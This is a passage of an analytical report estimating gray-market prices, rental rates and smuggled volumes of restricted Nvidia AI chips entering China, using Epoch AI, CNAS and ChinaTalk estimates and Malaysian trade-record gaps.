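A smuggler's earnings depend on what the smuggler pays, which may be close to the manufacturer's price if a front company can buy through ordinary channels. To measure how much the controls hurt Chinese buyers, it is better to compare the Chinese price with what an American buyer would pay for a server delivered equally fast. If that American price is $1.2 million, then about $650,000 of the gap between $550,000 and the Chinese price is due to a worldwide shortage and would exist without export controls.

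This uncertainty also affects the common statement that the premium was "about half over" the US price in 2025, which was the Financial Times's figure for the B200 in July. For the B300 at the end of the year, the Chinese price was 1.17 times the US price reported by Reuters, but 1.46 times the one reported by the Financial Times. By the formula in the previous section, the interception rate would be at most about 15% using the first ratio and about 32% using the second. A ratio of 1.17 is remarkably low for a trade in which people risk prison, and it would be lower still if the Chinese price included tax.

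Based on Reuters's US prices, the premium on a B300 server rose about fivefold between late 2025 and early December 2026, from 1.17 to 5.9 times the US price. The absolute markup rose about 31-fold, from $86,000 to $2.7 million. However, the starting markup is a small difference between two uncertain prices, so a 10% error in the $500,000 US price would change it by more than half. With the Financial Times's US price of $400,000 at both dates, the markup rises about 15-fold, from $186,000 to $2.8 million. The combination of US prices that gives the smallest rise, $400,000 at the start and $1.2 million at the end, still gives an 11-fold increase.

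If buyers are paying the late-2026 asking prices, the money available for smuggling a single server grew at least tenfold in about a year.

### Asking prices and actual sales

Caijing's investigation gives reasons to doubt that many people are completing deals. It describes a trader who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that someone there had 1,000 B300 servers in stock. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside a hotel where the owner was supposedly staying, and all of them were middlemen like him. After two months he had not completed a deal. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had also entered the business.

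When dozens of middlemen advertise the same few servers, their quotes can look like a large market with an agreed price. Buyers were also hard to verify. One sent a fake screenshot of large bank transactions as proof of funds.

The goods may still have existed. Another middleman told the magazine that he had counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100s and more than ten H200s in three Hong Kong warehouses in September. But he had gone there for a different purchase, of restricted servers with chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. A trading company took over that sale after his group failed to get the payment through.

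The price also depends on when the server arrives. In early August a Chinese technical services firm quoted $1.35 million for a B300 server delivered to Shenzhen in 8 to 12 weeks. On 8 September it showed 财经杂志 a purchase contract for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks at 10.3 million yuan, tax included, which is about $1.5 million, or 2.7 times the magazine's US price. Quotes for immediate delivery that month were above 15 million yuan, or 4 times the US price.

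The contract price is probably better evidence of what buyers were paying, but it understates what a server was worth because the seller might not deliver. A seller who sold the servers to someone else had to refund the buyer and pay a 30% penalty. At a contract price of 10.3 million yuan per server, breaking the contract was profitable once the price for immediate delivery passed about 13.4 million, which it already had. A buyer who understood this would agree only to a low price and would not count on receiving the server.

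According to the first trader, the servers for immediate sale came from sellers who had broken earlier contracts. In his example, a seller agrees to a price of 7 million yuan, but the market price passes 13 million by the time the server arrives. The seller pays the 30% penalty, sells to someone else and still comes out 3 to 4 million yuan ahead. Only one trader gave this explanation, but the arithmetic works. If he is right, the highest quotes came from the small share of servers whose sellers had broken earlier contracts, while many others changed hands at prices agreed months before.

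Sellers sometimes attached other conditions. One owner would sell a B300 server from stock only to a buyer who also ordered eight for later delivery, so the price of the first server was only part of the price of the deal. Large buyers may also have faced different prices. The technical services firm said that servers from what it called regular channels came in batches of at least 128, so a quote for a single server in Shenzhen is weak evidence of what a data-centre operator pays for a batch that size.

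The people quoting prices to journalists also have something to gain. A trader with stock wants buyers to expect further increases, and one looking for stock may want the opposite. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously, and several may have been repeating the same figure from the same chat group. In April 2026, Reuters's sources put the price at about 7 million yuan, but Caijing's put it at 5.5 to 7 million. At 5.5 million, the premium was about 1.5 rather than 1.9.

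The Financial Times saw contracts for B200 servers in 2025 but could not confirm the sales that dealers advertised on social media. It also could not confirm one distributor's claim to have sold ten racks of the GB200, a much larger Blackwell system, for nearly 40 million yuan each.

### Tax, extra parts and missing support

Even a confirmed sale price may not be directly comparable with the US price, because it may include Chinese tax. China charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary imports, while US business prices normally exclude sales tax. If the July 2025 price of B200 servers included Chinese tax, the premium before tax was 1.33 rather than 1.5. Caijing's contract price of 10.3 million yuan includes about 1.2 million of tax, and removing it lowers the premium from 2.7 to 2.4. Few reports state whether the price includes tax, and traders dispute this too. In the failed AMD deal, the seller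 was willing to cover only 10 of the 13 percentage points.

The 2025 B200 servers came with the software and other components needed to plug them straight into a data centre. Comparing them with a more basic US server would overstate the premium, although the Financial Times said it was comparing similar products. The September 2026 contract specified a B300 with "3T", apparently three terabytes of memory, which is expensive in itself.

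Measured premiums understate what buyers are really paying, because smuggled systems come without Nvidia service or repairs and so are worth less than legal ones. Some dealers let customers test a server before they pay, and DIGITIMES mentions dealers who offer after-sales service, but neither replaces a manufacturer's warranty on a machine that costs over a million dollars. If the lack of support makes a server worth 10% less to its buyer, paying 1.5 times the legal price for it is equivalent to paying about 1.67 times the legal price for a server with full support.

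By December 2026, the new smuggling routes through Europe mostly carried individual chips rather than complete servers, TechSpot reported, and customers had to build the chips into working systems after they arrived. The quoted price does not include the cost of assembly or of chips that turn out not to work.

Adjusting for tax and support could easily change a 2025 premium of 1.5 to 1.3 or 1.7. The adjustments matter much less for late 2026, when tax accounts for a small part of a gap of several hundred percent. The larger uncertainty about the late-2026 figures is how many servers were sold at those prices.

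### Rental prices

Large Chinese technology companies avoid holding restricted Nvidia hardware, partly because they fear US sanctions, so independent data-centre operators have been important buyers on the gray market. These operators rent out the computing power, so rent is the price many final users pay. Speculation also affects rents less than purchase prices, because people don't rent servers to resell them.

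In September 2024, the Financial Times reported the low Chinese rents mentioned earlier, about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* repeats the figure. That year, companies in China were paying about $400,000 for H100 servers on the gray market.

High purchase premiums can coexist with low rents because the premium reflects the cost of bringing one more chip into China, while the rent depends on how much capacity is already there. An owner with an idle server will accept any rent that covers electricity and upkeep, whatever the server originally cost. The low rents were also for the A100, which was four years old by then, while gray-market demand was highest for newer chips.

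Hardly anyone could have been buying A100s in 2024 at the 2023 price of $20,000 each to rent out servers at $6 an hour. At that rent, a server in use around the clock earns about $53,000 a year, so its eight A100s would take three years to pay for themselves, before any spending on electricity or the rest of the server. Either the price had already fallen a long way or the operators had bought earlier. At the late-2025 price of 200,000 yuan per server, the same rent would have covered the purchase in less than seven months.

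By 2026 the discount had disappeared. Pan and colleagues reported in April that rents for a B300 server had reached up to 190,000 yuan (about $27,800) a month on a one-year contract, or about $4.80 per chip per hour. Tom's Hardware reported that a Financial Times survey later that spring or summer found that rents in China matched or exceeded those in the United States. TechSpot reported a further rise by December but gave no figures.

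The April rent is reasonably consistent with the April purchase price. At 190,000 yuan a month, a server bought for 7 million yuan pays for itself in 37 months if it is never idle and running costs are ignored. An operator who could legally buy the same server for $550,000 and charge the same rent would need 20 months. Chinese operators therefore earned a lower return, but one a business could accept if it expected the chips to stay scarce.

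At 22 million yuan, the April rent would take almost ten years to cover the purchase price, longer than an AI server can be expected to remain competitive. To recover the price in 37 months, as before, the operator would have to charge about 600,000 yuan a month, or around $15 per chip per hour. If Chinese rents rose to that level by December, the 22 million yuan price is plausible as an ordinary business investment. If they rose much less, either very few buyers paid that price, or those who did expected to resell at a profit or had a pressing reason to own the server rather than rent it. A dated series of B300 rents inside China would be one of the best tests of the late-2026 prices.

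Outside China, however, B300 rents fell in November after the United States restricted the supply of computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad and Asian operators looked for American customers instead, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Sellers also offered thousands of B300s that, two people told CNBC, had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. These chips may have pushed down legal prices in Asia just as asking prices in Shenzhen peaked. If so, a smuggler who could buy from those sellers would have faced a wider gap between buying and selling prices than any comparison with US prices suggests.

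## Estimates of how many chips are smuggled

Nobody has counted the restricted AI chips that reach China, and the number can't be worked out from prices alone, so researchers estimate it indirectly. One way is to add up known smuggling cases and scale up the total to account for unknown ones. Another is to count dealers in China and multiply by what a typical dealer sells. Epoch AI did both in April 2026. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100e is the computing power of one H100, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second, so a B200 counts as more than two.

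These figures come from a Monte Carlo simulation. The researchers choose a plausible range for each uncertain input. A computer then draws a random value from each range, calculates a total, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The interval depends on the researchers' judgement about the inputs, unlike a poll's margin of error, which shrinks as more people answer.

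### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI compiled twelve alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025 using indictments and news investigations. They total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power. One is the US prosecution over servers from Super Micro (141,000 H100e), and the other concerns chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company (111,000 H100e).

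Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI reduced the figures before scaling them up. It assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips, were diverted to China. It then applied a general discount for inaccurate reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80% with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divided the result by the detection rate, the share of smuggled chips that authorities or journalists have learned of.

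The calculation is simple enough to do by hand with a middle value for each input:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Super Micro: 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| Ten other cases | 30,000 |
| Sum | 191,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy discount | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25% | 612,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000 for this side of the model, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the hand calculation covers almost all of that interval.

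| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Never detected (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million | 1.38 million |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

Varying the detection rate changes the total eightfold, more than any other input, yet the detection rate has the least evidence behind it. The total ranges from 467,000 to 719,000 depending on the accuracy discount, and from 322,000 to 902,000 depending on the assumptions about the two big cases.

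Epoch AI gives two different ranges for this rate. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The choice of range barely changes the central estimate but does change its low end, as the last two rows of the table show. It is unclear from the published results which range the simulation used.

The median detection rate of about 25% rests partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which Epoch AI puts detection at 25% and 33% respectively. A rate of 25% may be too high for chips. Tax authorities can demand records from suspects, whereas CNAS counted just six US export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reported limits on what they may investigate inside China. On the other hand, a buyer of $2.5 billion worth of servers is much easier to notice than a dealer who moves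 a few dozen chips. If investigators find most of the very large operations and few of the small ones, dividing every case by 25% exaggerates the total, because it implies that for every case like Super Micro's, three times as much smuggling remains undetected.

News since April 2026 gives reasons both to lower and to raise the estimate. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. Removing them lowers the hand-calculated total from 612,000 to 434,000. In November, however, The Information reported that a network of Chinese companies had moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s according to Tom's Hardware. It is unclear how many of them Megaspeed had bought. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026)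 also cautions that the account it relayed did not establish how much of the equipment physically entered the country.

If all 240,000 chips arrived by the end of 2025 and none were on Epoch AI's list, the known volume after discounts would rise from 153,000 to 345,000 H100e under the original treatment of Megaspeed. If the detection rate were still 25%, the estimated total would more than double to 1.38 million. But a large discovery is also a reason to think that less remains hidden. If the total was 660,000 all along, the detection rate would have risen from 23% to 52%. It is impossible to tell which of these is right from the number of known cases alone.

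### Counting dealers

The resale side of the model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and contacted 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 the following month and spoke to 11. CNAS used the Journal's count to estimate a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Epoch AI adopted those ranges for 2024 and widened the range for dealers to between 20 and 200 for 2025.

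The ranges are wide, so a sensible middle value is the geometric mean. This gives about 75 dealers selling 1,565 chips a year each, or 118,000 chips in total through dealers. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, while end users arrange the rest themselves, so dividing by 0.82 gives 144,000 smuggled chips for 2024. In the full simulation, dealers differ in size, and a few very large ones can raise the total well above this.

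The weakest part of CNAS's estimate is the number of chips sold per dealer. CNAS says news reports suggest an average of about 200 a year, which is the bottom of the range it chose. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell only 15,000 chips. Some single orders had run to thousands of chips, which gave CNAS a reason to assume a higher average. But it also concedes that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, so the typical dealer probably sells fewer chips than press coverage suggests.

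Dealers also sell to one another, and many middlemen may be advertising the same stock, as Caijing found in Shenzhen. CNAS's own search of three Chinese websites found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If the other sellers held similar amounts, the total would be roughly 100,000 chips. Some of those listings were probably fake, and others may have offered the same goods. The estimate could also be too low, since the biggest sellers have little need to advertise.

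For April to July 2025, when H20s were banned, Epoch AI allowed for dealers selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year. The Financial Times had reported that one company sold almost $400 million worth of servers in about three months. Epoch AI's overall estimate based on resales has a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Gray-market prices offer a rough check on these volumes. Epoch AI's final estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips. At about $55,000 each, in line with that year's reported prices, Chinese buyers would have spent around $15 billion. That is a large sum, but less than the almost $18 billion China spent on H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the ban in April 2025. The top of the 2025 interval, 751,000 chips, would have cost buyers about $41 billion. Spending that much is possible, but it would be surprising in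 a market made up largely of independent data-centre operators and small dealers.

### Combining the two sides

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so the estimates of diversion and of use in China measure the same quantity. In each run of the simulation, Epoch AI drew one value from each estimate and took a weighted average, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. This produced the headline figure of 660,000.

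The combined estimate is close to the resale median of 700,000, even though the diversion median of 530,000 has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Suppose each distribution is equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1.5 million, so each median is 500,000. Averaging one draw from each gives 900,000 or more in five of the nine possible pairs, so the median rises to 900,000. The chance of getting the lowest value also falls from one in three to one in nine. Averaging therefore raises the median and narrows the interval, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

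The narrower interval is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent. Some probably are, since one side relies mainly on court documents and the other on dealer counts. But several of the same orders appear in both sets of evidence, and the servers that the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may be some of those in the Super Micro case. A more cautious method is to treat each side as equally likely to be right and pick one at random in each run. That would put the median between 530,000 and 700,000, and the 90% interval at roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

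Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above the roughly 300,000 H100e it found in public allegations. But its own intervals extend below that figure, to 290,000 for the combined estimate and 180,000 for diversion, because the discounts for false or unproven allegations can outweigh the allowance for undetected smuggling.

### What the other estimates add

Two other estimates are widely cited. In June 2025, CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, added 312,000 H100e for 2025, for a total of 452,000. Epoch AI compiled the figures in the table, which are medians with 90% intervals in brackets.

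| Period | Unit | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024 | H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Chips | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025 | H100e | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | H100e | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

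The three medians are close, but the estimates are far from independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and counted each chip as one H100e, although Epoch AI calculates that CNAS's mix of chips, about a third of them A100s, was equivalent to only 103,000 H100s. The resale side of Epoch AI's estimate uses CNAS's ranges for dealers and sales. All three studies draw on the same handful of news investigations, so if the Wall Street Journal's count of dealers was misleading, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

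For 2025, both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI rely on the Super Micro allegations. ChinaTalk's median estimate was 240,000 H100 equivalents before the charges became public and 312,000 afterwards, so a single case raised it by 30%. The part of Epoch AI's model that covers diversion in 2024 and 2025 is the only substantial part of any of these models that is not based on the CNAS work.

The estimates also differ on who does the smuggling, even though they agree on the total. CNAS modelled two routes, one through many small dealers and the other through cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert some of them. It estimated only a 20% chance that the second route was in use in 2024. Yet two very large buyers account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases. This matters for enforcement because a few large buyers are easier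 to shut down than a hundred small dealers.

The estimates all show that smuggled computing power grew much faster than the number of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 66% more chips in 2025 than in 2024, with three times the total computing power, because about half of the 2025 chips were from the Blackwell generation. The fixed costs of smuggling would favour a shift to more powerful chips.

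*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. This figure is about equally close to ChinaTalk's total in H100 equivalents and Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, so it is probably one of those estimates rather than new evidence.

### The share depends on the total

According to Epoch AI, 660,000 H100e was about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and roughly a third of China's. For China's other sources of computing power, ChinaTalk counts about 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers and just over 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the leakage rate can be calculated against several totals.

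| Smuggled chips as a share of | Using Epoch AI's 660,000 | Using ChinaTalk's 452,000 |
|---|---|---|
| World stock (about 20 million H100e) | 3% | 2% |
| Chinese stock plus computing power rented abroad | 22% | 16% |
| All chips inside China | 33% | 25% |
| Foreign chips inside China | 59% | 50% |

Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes Nvidia as calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket". That is a fair description of smuggled chips as a share of the world's total. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about 1 million H100e to its world total, which is more than its central estimate of smuggling. But smuggling is a major source of China's supply. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, smuggled chips would account for more than half of the AI computing power in the country.

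CNAS estimates lower shares for 2024, with smuggled chips providing about 10% of the computing power China acquired for training models and 6% of what it acquired for running them. These shares cover one year's acquisitions rather than the whole stock, and China could still buy H20s legally that year. CNAS also made a generous allowance for Huawei chips manufactured in Taiwan.

H100e is an imperfect unit for these comparisons. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as well as their specifications suggest. The unit also understates the H20 because it doesn't account for memory speed. These errors can move China's shares by several percentage points in either direction, but they hardly affect the world share.

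### How past forecasts turned out

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023) predicted that smugglers linked to China could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Its best guess for 2023 was in the hundreds. That guess is consistent with Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, which said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large H100 smuggling operations by early 2024.

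The forecast for 2024 was too low. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had given a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips that year if they made a concerted effort. Their later estimate was eleven times that number. Comparing two estimates by the same people is a weak test, but reported deals also suggest that the forecast was too low. Three H100 orders totaled about 9,200 chips. Allen says journalists at The Information spoke to members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of having completed deals worth more than $100 million. At about $50,000 a chip, eight such networks would have moved at least 16,000 chips.

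The simulations behind the 2023 forecast were more accurate than its headline estimate. Their results ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, and the upper bound implied that smugglers might take about 4% of all the AI chips made in 2025. Epoch AI's 3% is a share of the accumulated stock, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but actual smuggling seems to have been close to what CNAS considered the best case for smugglers.

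Grunewald forecast that about 20,000 B300-equivalents would be smuggled in 2026. That is 46,000 to 70,000 H100e, depending on whether the B300 is rated on 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, and at least 85% below Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The forecast depended on legal H200s meeting most of the demand. They were expected to supply about 60% of the 320,000 B300-equivalents that China would acquire over the year, or at least 440,000 H200s. By November, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China, less than a tenth of the expected number, because Beijing was holding up imports.

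The forecast of smuggling was probably too low as well, because the main legal substitute was largely missing. But US enforcement tightened during the year, so smuggling could have fallen even as unmet demand grew.

### No estimate for 2026

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2026. The estimates from Epoch AI, CNAS and ChinaTalk stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, and Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* covers only 2024 and 2025. Without an estimate of volume for 2026, we cannot tell whether more or fewer chips arrived as prices rose that year.

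Repeating the 2025 methods would not help much. Most cases from 2026 are probably still unknown, so an estimate based on known cases would have to assume a detection rate even less certain than the one for earlier years. Counting dealers would not help much either, because so many middlemen with no chips to sell have entered the market.

A random sample of chips would give a much better answer. CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS keep a registry of exported chips, pick some at random and ask their owners to produce them. To be 90% sure of catching at least one missing chip when 10,000 out of 1 million have been smuggled, inspectors would need to check

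ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 10,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 229 chips

If 3% of all chips were missing, 76 checks should be enough to find one. Checking 2,000 would turn up about 60 missing chips and put the true share between roughly 2.3% and 3.8%, a far narrower range than any published estimate. CNAS thought a full programme would cost about $11 million a year. The programme would need a complete registry and inspections that are hard to fool. Allen describes smugglers who used false serial numbers to pass an inspection after their servers had gone to China.

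## Trade and registry records on Southeast Asian routes

Until somebody runs such inspections, the best substitutes are records that traders, buyers and borrowers file for other reasons, such as customs declarations, procurement notices and loan registrations. Most of what researchers have found in these records concerns Southeast Asia. The records don't depend on dealers' claims, but many show only that chips reached a country near China, where Chinese companies may be using them legally.

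### Why the chips go to Southeast Asia

Singapore is the region's financial and trading centre, so many companies sign contracts, borrow and send invoices there, but it has less room for data centres. It temporarily banned new ones, partly because of the strain on power and water, according to Fortune (2025). Many developers built across the strait in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) attributes Malaysia's data-centre boom to fairly cheap infrastructure, favourable investment policies and rising regional demand, and puts investment since 2021 at more than $43 billion.

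Companies also make servers in Johor. According to TrendForce (2025), Super Micro's plant there began shipping in late 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn assembles racks nearby. Thailand came later and is less well documented. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* (2026) reported that Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, began talks in early 2026 to raise about $6 billion for expansion in Thailand.

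Until November 2026, the law also let most buyers in all three countries import advanced chips without a US licence. Malaysia did not control the export of Nvidia servers until mid-2025. Washington asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every Nvidia shipment, according to Fortune (2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits to export, transship or transit US-made high-performance chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025).

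A Chinese company can use a chip that arrives in Johor in two ways. Someone can ship it on to China, which is called transshipment and breaks US law, or it can stay in Johor while the company uses it over the internet, which is called remote rental and has generally been legal. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, in a deal worth more than $2.5 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025).

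The policy institute Pacific Forum groups overseas data centres and server supply chains together as a "black compute network". That makes sense for assessing how much computing power Chinese companies can use. It is misleading for estimating smuggling, because a chip rented in an overseas data centre never enters China and nobody pays the Shenzhen price for it.

Rental also makes import records hard to interpret. Taiwan recorded $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025, up 366% from a year earlier, according to *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* (Tom's Hardware, 2025). *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, also from Tom's Hardware, gives $1.12 billion for January and $2.74 billion for April, bringing the total for the three months to $5.7 billion. Smugglers may have bought some of this equipment, but data centres with real customers also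 bought some, and some buyers were rushing to buy before a planned US limit on chip exports to most countries.

### Comparing two countries' records of the same trade

A shipment between two countries should appear in trade records twice, as an export from one and an import to the other. Economists call these paired figures mirror statistics. If only one country recorded the shipment, someone may have had a reason to hide it from the other.

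Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made the method well known with *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), a study of "missing imports" in China. For each type of product, they compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong:

gap = log(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − log(imports recorded by China)

Two countries' trade records never match exactly, so a gap alone proves little. Fisman and Wei therefore looked at how the gap varied across products. Each extra percentage point of Chinese tax was associated with about 3% more evasion. The gap was also wider where a similar product carried a lower tax, which suggests that importers were mislabelling goods. Freight costs and clerical errors would not vary with tax rates in this way.

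Smuggled chips should show up as exports missing from the exporting country's records. Fisman and Wei studied a similar case, the antiques trade, in *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009). Many countries forbid the export of antiquities that US buyers may legally import, so a smuggler has more reason to deceive customs in the exporting country than in the United States. The United States recorded more antiques arriving than the source countries recorded leaving, and the gap was wider for countries with more corruption. Toys from the same countries showed no such pattern.

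A trader moving a server from Malaysia to China in 2025 was in a similar position. The US was pressing Malaysian officials to stop such shipments, while Chinese officials had little reason to object. A Chinese buyer might even want a proper import record, since businesses need one to reclaim value-added tax.

### The Malaysian gap

Juniewicz found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 8,000 servers containing 64,000 chips, about a seventh of Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled in those years.

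Juniewicz describes the data as "consistent with" smuggling. The two totals alone can't support a stronger claim, because such records can disagree for several ordinary reasons.

| Innocent cause | How it creates a gap | How much of the $3.2 billion it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | Import values usually include them and export values do not | Less than $0.1 billion |
| Timing | Goods leave in one year and arrive in the next | Little, over a two-year period |
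| Valuation | The two sides declare different prices for the same server | Some, but not most |
| Product codes | One side files the goods as servers and the other as parts | Possibly most |
| Re-exports and origin | Malaysia lists the next stop, while China lists where the goods were made | Possibly most |
| Transit | Export statistics usually leave out goods that only pass through | Possibly most |

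Of the larger causes of the gap, differences in declared value are the easiest to put an upper limit on. Suppose Malaysian exporters declared the manufacturer's price and Chinese importers declared the gray-market price. In 2024 and 2025 the gray-market price was at most about twice the manufacturer's, so $0.6 billion of recorded exports would become at most about $1.2 billion of imports, still $2.6 billion less than China recorded.

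Product codes are a bigger problem. Customs heading 8471 covers both cheap notebooks and Nvidia's most expensive servers, while separate accelerators fall under heading 8473, according to TrendForce. The trade totals don't distinguish an honest disagreement about the code from a deliberate false declaration. False declarations do occur. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport whose papers described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If those servers had reached China and the importer had declared them correctly, they would have widened the gap between the two countries' totals. Comparing the countries' totals for both headings combined would show how much of the gap is due to classification under different headings.

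The origin of the servers may matter most, because China's statistics normally list imports by the country where the goods were made. If a distributor in Hong Kong buys a server assembled in Johor and sells it in Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. That sale could be legal, because many servers contain no restricted accelerator and H20 servers needed no US licence until April 2025. Adding Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would put an upper limit on this effect. The same rule can hide smuggling, since China should record a server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan.

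Transit is an innocent explanation only if the goods are legal. The airport seizures took place in a free trade zone, where goods can change planes without formally entering Malaysia. In October 2026 customs officers there found another 30 servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were described as electric components and were bound for a second Asian country without a permit. Officials linked them to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June. A successful shipment of this kind might never appear in Malaysia's export figures, however it was declared.

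Fisman and Wei's approach suggests a better test than the size of the gap. If smuggling is the cause, the gap should have widened after April 2025, when the H20 began to require a licence, and again after July, when Malaysia introduced permits. There should be no similar gap for Malaysian notebooks sold to China or Malaysian servers sold to Japan, and if there is, bookkeeping is the better explanation.

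The test would be harder to apply to 2026. Chinese customs began holding H200s that January, which gave importers a reason to deceive officials at both ends of the route. The gap could then shrink even if just as many chips were reaching China.

### Individual shipments and university purchases

Some trade databases describe individual shipments, which avoids the problem of broad product codes. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the price of one eight-chip B200 server.

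That is about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. But C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it would have missed a server declared as "computer components". A search like this mostly finds traders who saw no need to hide what they were shipping. The results are good evidence that the routes exist, but they don't reliably show how much the routes carry.

C4ADS also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. The average price was about $30,400 a chip, or $26,900 before tax if the contracts included value-added tax.

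The prices the universities paid are best compared with other prices for single chips, or with a server's price divided by eight, after allowing for the server's other parts. Epoch AI values an H100 at about $25,000. Gray-market H100 servers cost about $50,000 per chip in 2024, and H200 servers about $41,000 per chip in January 2026. By comparison, the universities paid surprisingly little, perhaps 10% to 20% more than the legal price if they were buying H100s.

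The real premium may have been higher. The suppliers bundled the chips into contracts worth millions of dollars, so they could have charged a modest price for the chips and made their money on other items. The average also depends heavily on which models the universities bought. If 14 of the 56 were RTX 5090 gaming cards at about $3,000 each, the other 42 cost an average of $39,500.

### Megaspeed

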